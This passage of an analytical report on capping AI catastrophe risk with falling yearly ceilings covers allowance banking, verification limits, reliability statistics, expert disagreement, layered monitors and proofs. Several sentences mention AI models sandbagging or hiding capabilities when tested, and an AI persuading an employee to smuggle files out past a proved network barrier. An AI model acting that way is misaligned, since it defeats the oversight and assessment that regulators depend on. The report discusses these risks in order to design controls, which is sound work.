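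Discounting saved allowance each year works better if the savings shrink faster than the ceiling. With a 20 percent annual discount, a developer that has used half its allowance every year can never run a risk of more than five times the current year's ceiling. With a 10 percent discount, savings shrink only as fast as the ceiling in schedule A, so the maximum risk keeps growing relative to the ceiling, from six times in year 11 to 26 times in year 51.

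Expiry is simpler, but it encourages developers to use their saved allowance before they lose it. Ellerman and Montero point out that companies in a pollution programme emit more in its last years if they cannot carry allowances into a stricter one that follows. A developer whose savings are about to expire might likewise run a risky experiment it would otherwise have skipped. A gradual discount creates less of a rush because no single date matters much.

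A cap on saved allowance gives the firmest guarantee. If each developer can hold savings no larger than its own current ceiling, the industry's risk in any year can never exceed twice that year's ceiling, even if every developer uses its savings at once. However, developers soon reach the cap and then have no incentive to save more. The cap also falls with the ceiling, so under schedule A no developer could take a step with a risk of 0.1 percent from year 8 onward. A regulator who wants to allow a larger step could approve it as an exception after a fresh assessment, instead of letting old savings cover it automatically.

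The EU method of reducing new supply would work badly for AI. If developers used half their allowance for ten years, a cut equal to 24 percent of their savings would be 0.078 points, more than twice the year-11 ceiling. Cancelling new allowance would shut down developers without savings and leave existing savings untouched, so an AI regulator would have to cancel saved allowance instead.

### Revising savings and restricting loans

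The regulator should also recalculate savings whenever an estimate of past hazard rises. In the earlier example, half the savings disappear if new evidence shows that the past hazard was 1.5 times the estimate, and all of them disappear if it was twice the estimate. Recalculating works only if the evidence arrives before the developer uses the savings. It also gives the developer a reason to hide such evidence, so the penalty for concealment would have to be larger than the savings at stake.

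A more cautious rule would calculate savings from a high estimate of the hazard. If the central estimate is half the ceiling but assessors cannot rule out a hazard of nine tenths of the ceiling, the developer would save a tenth of its allowance instead of half. After ten years it would have saved 0.065 points instead of 0.326. Research that narrows the uncertainty could increase these savings, so the developer would have a reason to pay for it.

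It is less clear how a regulator should treat overspending. If the true hazard was three times the estimate, the regulator could deduct 0.326 points from the developer's future ceilings. Past risk that did not lead to a catastrophe leaves nothing to repair, so the deduction would mainly be a deterrent. It would also use up nearly all of schedule A's remaining allowance from year 11, and might force the developer to close. For an honest mistake, it is probably enough to cancel the savings and tighten future estimates.

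Borrowing should be banned in most cases, but how well a ban works depends on how often developers must balance their accounts. Hasegawa and Salant note that emissions programmes check compliance once a year or less often, which in effect lets firms borrow between checks. An AI developer under a yearly check could use its whole annual allowance in January and promise to switch everything off for the rest of the year. Requiring developers to balance their accounts monthly would limit this.

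If a government permits loans, charging interest discourages borrowing but also makes the loans harder to repay. In the example of the replacement system, the developer repays in year 16 without interest and in year 19 at 10 percent a year. At 20 percent, it never repays, because the falling ceiling leaves it less allowance for repayment each year while the interest stays high. Before approving a loan, a lender should therefore check that the developer can repay it under the later ceilings. The lender should refuse any loan that depends on a safety improvement nobody has demonstrated.

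## When the ceiling is too low to check

A regulator can enforce a ceiling only if someone can tell whether a developer is under it. The verification limit is the lowest ceiling that assessors can show a system meets, using the available evidence. A ceiling that keeps falling eventually falls below any fixed verification limit, and it may do so within a few years. If assessors could verify hazards down to 1 in 10,000 a year, schedule B (the power law) would fall below that level in year 8, schedule C (stepwise) in year 21 and schedule A (geometric) in year 23. By then each schedule would have used more than 90 percent of its 1 percent total. But whether the total is finite depends on the later years, when nobody could check compliance.

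### What a clean test record can show

The simplest evidence is a series of tests without a failure. If a system fails each of n independent tests with probability p, it passes them all with probability (1 − p)^n, which is below 5 percent when p is above about 3/n. So n tests without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n at 95 percent confidence, but they can't show that the rate is any lower. For a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year, a developer would need about 30,000 system-years without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure.

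The ceiling covers all the copies of a model together. If a company runs a million copies, each may carry a risk of only 1 in 10 billion a year, and showing that takes 30 billion copy-years. The company would have to test a million copies for 30,000 years, or test for one year with 30,000 times as many copies as it normally runs. A million copies could complete 30,000 system-years in 11 days, but that would be enough only if the ceiling applied to each copy separately.

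The tests also have to resemble real use, and the system has to stay the same. Companies replace their leading models every few months, and testing has to start over each time. Experience from real use adds very little evidence. If the whole fleet goes a year without causing a catastrophe, that rules out only rates above 3 catastrophes a year, at which at least one would have been 95 percent likely.

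AI safety tests are often not independent either. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues) points out that benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily, and that models may deliberately underperform when they detect a test. If 30,000 test questions carry only as much independent information as 300, a perfect score supports a failure-rate ceiling of 1 in 100 per question, and only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and calls for better probabilistic measures and a map of what benchmarks can and cannot measure.

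### Lessons from ultra-reliable software

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem when computers took over flight controls. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until its first failure would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

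By one definition, a system is ultrareliable if its failure rate is below 1 in 10 million per hour, or about 0.088 percent a year. Schedules A and B fall below that level in year 3, and schedule C in year 6.

Finding and fixing faults makes software better, but the improvement soon becomes too slow to demonstrate. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, successive repairs cut the share of inputs that caused a failure from 98 percent to 0.08 percent. They calculated that if later repairs worked equally well, programmers would have to remove about 17 faults in all to reach a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Finding the last fault would take 42 years, even with tests running a thousand times faster than normal operation. Across the six programs in the data, this time ranged from 19 to 66 years.

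In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so those that remain rarely cause failures, and each repair improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one.

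They also calculated what an assessor with no prior knowledge should conclude from a clean record. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of lasting as long again. A developer's past successes help only modestly. After n successful products out of n, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so a company that has produced ten safe model generations would still have a 1 in 12 chance of failing with the eleventh. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for AI models that gain new abilities with each generation.

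Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the problem and found that their basic conclusion still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubts then are whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that marks the results recognises every failure. They also rejected a claim often attributed to them, that nobody can verify software beyond some fixed level of reliability. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. A nuclear protection system might need only a few lines of code, while air traffic control needs a huge network of interacting programs. A large AI model, with billions of learned parameters that nobody wrote by hand, is presumably even harder to verify.

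### Stronger claims from prior beliefs

An assessor can claim a bound lower than 3/n by combining the tests with other knowledge, such as how engineers designed the system. But the conclusion may then rest entirely on what the assessor believed beforehand. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 examples, an assessor wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe in the million hours before the tests begin.

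Later work on conservative Bayesian inference tries to limit this problem. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) lets the assessor state one modest belief instead of a probability for every possible failure rate. The calculation then uses the least favourable set of probabilities that fits this belief. *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) applies the approach to the belief that a program might have no faults.

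Suppose an assessor gives a probability θ to a hazard of exactly zero. In the worst case, all the remaining probability belongs to hazards just above the ceiling c, because these are the hardest to detect. After n failure-free years, the odds that the system is under the ceiling are then

θ/(1 − θ) × e^(cn)

These odds have to reach 19 to 1 for 95 percent confidence. The table shows the testing this requires for a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year.

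| Prior probability that the hazard is zero | Failure-free system-years needed |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 29,400 |
| 80 percent | 15,600 |
| 90 percent | 7,500 |
| 95 percent | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 50 percent confident has almost no advantage over one with no prior belief, while one who starts at 95 percent needs no tests. The kind of belief matters as much as its strength. If the assessor is 90 percent sure that the hazard is below the ceiling, but not that it is zero, then in the worst case it is just below the ceiling. No feasible amount of testing can distinguish that hazard from one just above the ceiling, so testing doesn't raise the assessor's confidence.

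If a system has a 90 percent chance of carrying no hazard at all, it has at least a 90 percent chance of never causing a catastrophe, whereas a system with a known hazard of 1 in a million a year will almost certainly cause one eventually if people run it forever. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good development practice is evidence for a system's "probability of perfection", the chance that it has no hazard, but is weak evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. For AI, the argument is most convincing for small components that engineers fully understand, or for models too weak to cause a catastrophe. It is hard to see what would justify 90 percent confidence that a highly capable model could never cause one.

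### How far apart the experts are

When tests can't show whether a developer complies, a regulator has to rely on judgment. The AI Futures Project, for example, proposes averaging the estimates of outside assessors. But experts' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ by much more than the ceiling would fall each year under any schedule.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 percent. If the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years, these figures correspond to hazards of 0.039 and 0.0049 percent a year. AI would then exceed schedule A's ceiling from year 10 by the experts' figure and from year 30 by the superforecasters'.

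Discussion did not bring the two sides much closer. In a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics debate for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. In terms of cumulative hazard, the final estimates still differed by a factor of 186. Schedule A's ceiling takes about 50 years to fall by that factor.

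Averaging assessors' estimates gives a single number that depends on the method. Suppose one assessor puts the hazard at 1 in 100 a year and another at 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, while the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is about 1 in 3,200. These differ by a factor of about 16, and schedule A takes 26 years to lower the ceiling by that much.

With an ordinary weighted average, a low ceiling also gives the most worried assessor something close to a veto. Under a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, a single assessor who estimates 1 in 100 puts the average over the limit if that assessor's weight is above 1 percent. A government could drop outliers, but it would then ignore the warnings that a catastrophe rule is meant to catch.

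The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would press assessors to find their systems safe, and that it is hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure. It also warns that a badly run risk assessment could displace rules that are harder to game. A government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it dislikes, which would be much harder under a common limit on compute. Koessler and colleagues note that a risk threshold gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and they consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide alone whether a company may proceed. For the most capable systems, the verification limit may already be above schedule A's first ceiling of 0.1 percent.

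### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Even a careful assessment with a very low result may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that the chance of a flaw in the analysis can be much larger than the risk it reports. They split the probability of a catastrophe in two:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

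A published risk estimate usually gives only the probability of catastrophe if the analysis is sound. Suppose a safety assessment reports a hazard of 1 in 1 million a year. If the analysis has a 1 percent chance of being badly flawed, and the hazard in that case would be 1 percent a year, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year. A regulator should therefore believe that the hazard is about 100 times the reported one. Further work that lowers the reported figure to 1 in 10 million would hardly change this total.

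Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not contribute to the explosion. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, reports that US nuclear power operators must show a risk of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. In about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, five power reactor cores melted in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, a rate of 1 per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison with the US limit is rough because those reactors did not all have to meet it.

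The total can be finite even if an analysis might be wrong. If one analysis covers a system forever, and the hazard it estimates has a finite total, a 1 percent chance that it is flawed adds at most 1 percentage point to the probability of catastrophe over all time. But AI companies keep building new systems, and each one needs a new analysis. If each year's new analysis has a 1 percent chance of a flaw, and a flaw carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe that year, flaws add 1 in 10,000 to the total every year without end. To keep the total finite, assessors would have to make serious errors less and less often, or the consequences of an error would have to shrink.

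### Whether AI models can judge safety research

Regulators may want AI models to do some of the assessment, since falling ceilings require ever more evidence and experienced safety researchers are scarce. In August, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested a related skill, judging proposals for AI safety experiments. They asked experienced researchers to rate proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. From the researchers' most confident ratings, they built 92 pairs of proposals in which one was clearly preferred. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the preference 77 percent of the time.

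The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the models are hard to rank.

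The test may understate what models can do. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. A reader in the online discussion of *TASTE* estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The human scores are also a weak standard, because the researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time before discussion.

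Models do much better when an experiment produces a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models design a series of experiments on eight AI research tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same result, at about a thirtieth of the cost. AI may therefore produce safety evidence much faster than anyone can judge its value. Neither test measures how well models estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and nobody can score those estimates against known answers.

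### Estimates that fall without any improvement

An assessor's estimate of an unknown constant hazard falls with every year of survival, as in the earlier example that starts from an average of 0.1 percent a year, and a regulator could mistake this for growing safety. The fall is much steeper at first if the assessor begins by considering every yearly probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n safe years, Bayes' rule gives each value p a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n, and the average is

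1/(n + 2)

Littlewood and Strigini apply the same formula to a developer's past successes. The estimate starts at 1 in 2, falls to 1 in 12 after ten safe years and reaches 1 in 102 after a hundred. The eighth safe year lowers it from 1 in 9 to 1 in 10, exactly the 10 percent cut that schedule A requires, even though nobody has made anything safer.

The estimates again fall only hyperbolically, so their total is infinite. An assessor who used this method alone would need 9,998 safe years before reporting a hazard of 1 in 10,000.

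When a hazard estimate falls, a regulator can check whether the hazard itself fell by asking developers which change to their systems reduced it, and by re-estimating the hazard of earlier systems with the new evidence. If the old and new systems get the same revised estimate, only the assessor's knowledge has improved.

### Stopping the decline at the verification limit

Regulators often set drinking-water limits at the lowest level that laboratories can measure. The US Environmental Protection Agency sets a health goal for each contaminant and a separate limit that water suppliers must meet. For benzene, which causes cancer, the goal is zero and the limit is 5 micrograms per litre, the lowest level that laboratories could measure reliably when the agency adopted the limit in 1987. In 2024 the agency did the same for two of the industrial chemicals known as PFAS, setting a goal of zero and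 a limit of 4 nanograms per litre.

An AI law could likewise lower its ceiling until it reached the verification limit and then hold it there. Companies and courts would know what evidence counts, and assessors would not have to certify numbers they can't support. But a constant ceiling adds up to an infinite total, so the long-run result depends on whether verification keeps improving. The table shows the risk permitted from year 23 onwards if the ceiling follows schedule A down to 1 in 10,000 a year and then the verification limit. Schedule A itself would permit another 0.098 percentage points over all time.

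| Verification limit after year 23 | Risk permitted in the next 100 years | Risk permitted over all time |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 point | Infinite |
| Falls in proportion to 1 over the year number | 0.39 points | Infinite |
| Halves every 50 years | 0.75 points | 1.0 point |
| Halves every 10 years | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

The second row is roughly what assessors would get from clean operating experience alone, because the statistical limit is 3/n. A finite total requires better verification methods as well as more years of data. Research on checking AI systems therefore matters as much to the long-run total as research on making them safe.

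Better measurement would not automatically lower the ceiling. In 1980 the European Community limited each pesticide in drinking water to 0.1 micrograms per litre, roughly the lowest concentration laboratories could then detect. Laboratories can now detect much lower concentrations, but the EU kept the limit when it revised the law in 2020. An AI law would need to schedule regular reviews of the verification limit and require the ceiling to drop automatically once assessors can verify a lower one.

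### Requiring safeguards instead of a number

Regulators could list the protections each system must have instead of estimating its hazard. Software safety standards mostly work this way. They recommend stricter development practices for more critical software, without showing that the practices achieve a particular failure rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one standard offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of the development process, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results.

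This can work well in practice. *Design for Validation* recounts that British officials certified the Airbus A320, whose flight controls depend on software, although the Civil Aviation Authority's head of avionics admitted that they could not fully verify the software. Airliners with similar controls have since flown for decades with a very good safety record. But regulators could monitor that record and ground the aircraft if problems appeared. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that, even after twenty years, the industry had collected little hard evidence on whether its recommended practices work.

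A fixed list of safeguards cannot make the total finite, because constant protection leaves at best a constant hazard. The list would have to grow, so a law could require another layer of protection on set dates, for example one about every 22 years if each layer cut the hazard tenfold, as schedule A assumes. Inspectors can count the layers, but the total is finite only if each new layer reduces the hazard by enough.

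British nuclear law has a more flexible version of a declining ceiling. Behrens and Özcan explain that operators must reduce risk until further reduction would cost disproportionately more than it is worth. This standard tightens without new legislation as long as safety technology keeps getting cheaper, but if that progress stops, the ceiling stops falling and the total risk allowed over all years becomes infinite.

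Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators choose an acceptable level of risk, work out which capabilities could push a system above it and which safeguards would keep the system below it, and then mainly enforce those capability thresholds and safeguards. A declining ceiling could serve as the acceptable level. Each cut would trigger a review of the safeguards instead of an argument about whether a company's hazard is 0.006 or 0.009 percent. The reliability of the total would depend on the analysis behind each review.

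### Combining layers and proofs

Several safeguards might together bring the hazard very low, even if assessors can check each one only to a modest level. If three independent safeguards each fail 1 percent of the time, all three will fail together once in a million attempts. Testing each safeguard to the 1 percent level takes about 300 failure-free trials.

This again depends on the layers failing independently, which nobody can verify without extensive testing. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that each fail once in a million runs. The system fails if at least two versions fail at once. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure is about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour. To show that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would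 need as much testing as for the whole system.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that separate development increases reliability somewhat. But even safeguards with nothing in common can fail together, because some situations are harder than others. Suppose 1 in 100 attacks is hard, and each of two monitors independently misses half of the hard attacks and none of the easy ones. Each monitor then misses 1 attack in 200. Multiplying those two rates suggests that both would miss the same attack 1 time in 40,000, but they do so 1 time in 400.

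Machine-checked proofs can cover some of this gap. A proof can establish that a program which limits an AI system's network access never opens a forbidden connection. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that no real problem was yet simple enough for proofs to give practically complete assurance. Since then, engineers have proved important properties of real software, including the operating-system kernel seL4 in 2009. Littlewood and Strigini also objected that a proof is about a formal description, which may not match the world, and that objection still applies. No proof about the network program would cover an AI system that persuades an employee to carry files out on a memory stick.

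A simple component with a proof also works well alongside a complex one. Littlewood and Rushby analysed systems with two safeguards, the second of which may be perfect. The chance that both fail on a given attempt is at most the first safeguard's failure rate times the probability that the second is imperfect. If a monitor misses 1 attack in 1,000 and the proved component has a 1 percent chance of containing any flaw, the bound is 1 in 100,000. The bound holds even if the safeguards' failures on each attack aren't independent, provided the doubts about the two safeguards are unrelated.

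A proof can limit long-run risk better than a low failure rate can, because it can remove a danger altogether. A 1 percent chance that the proof or its assumptions are wrong adds at most 1 percentage point to the total risk over all time, however many attacks occur, whereas a monitor that misses a fixed share of attacks adds risk every year. Developers would lose much of this advantage if they replaced the proved component every year, because the chances of error in the successive proofs would also have to add up to a finite total. They would still need other ways to keep the risks the proof doesn't cover under the ceiling.

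### Prohibiting what nobody can assess

The strictest response is to ban any system that its developer cannot show to be under the ceiling. Littlewood and Strigini argue that if nobody can demonstrate the required safety, people should either not use the system or openly accept a weaker requirement as a political choice. If the verification limit stayed at 1 in 10,000, then from year 23 schedule A would prohibit every system capable of causing a catastrophe, including those that were in fact safe.

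A ban would keep the total finite on paper, but the actual total depends on whether people obey it and on what happens to models that are already in public hands. Suppose each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone secretly runs a prohibited system, and a 1 in 100 chance that this leads to catastrophe. The annual risk then never falls below 1 in 100,000, so the total grows without limit, though slowly. Inspectors may find it easier to detect a secret data centre than a small probability of catastrophe in a legal one.

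A ban could let developers keep using AI systems whose capabilities are clearly too limited to cause a catastrophe. Capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk, according to Koessler and colleagues. A regulator would still have to detect models that hide their capabilities, and consider what many limited systems could do together.

The prospect of a ban would also give companies a reason to build systems that others can check. *Design for Validation* recommends designing critical systems so that their reliability does not depend on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. An AI company might choose a less capable model with reasoning that assessors can follow, or put a simple barrier, proved to work, between a powerful model and dangerous equipment. A ban could leave that company as the only one still allowed to sell, whereas it would otherwise probably lose customers to rivals with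 more capable models.
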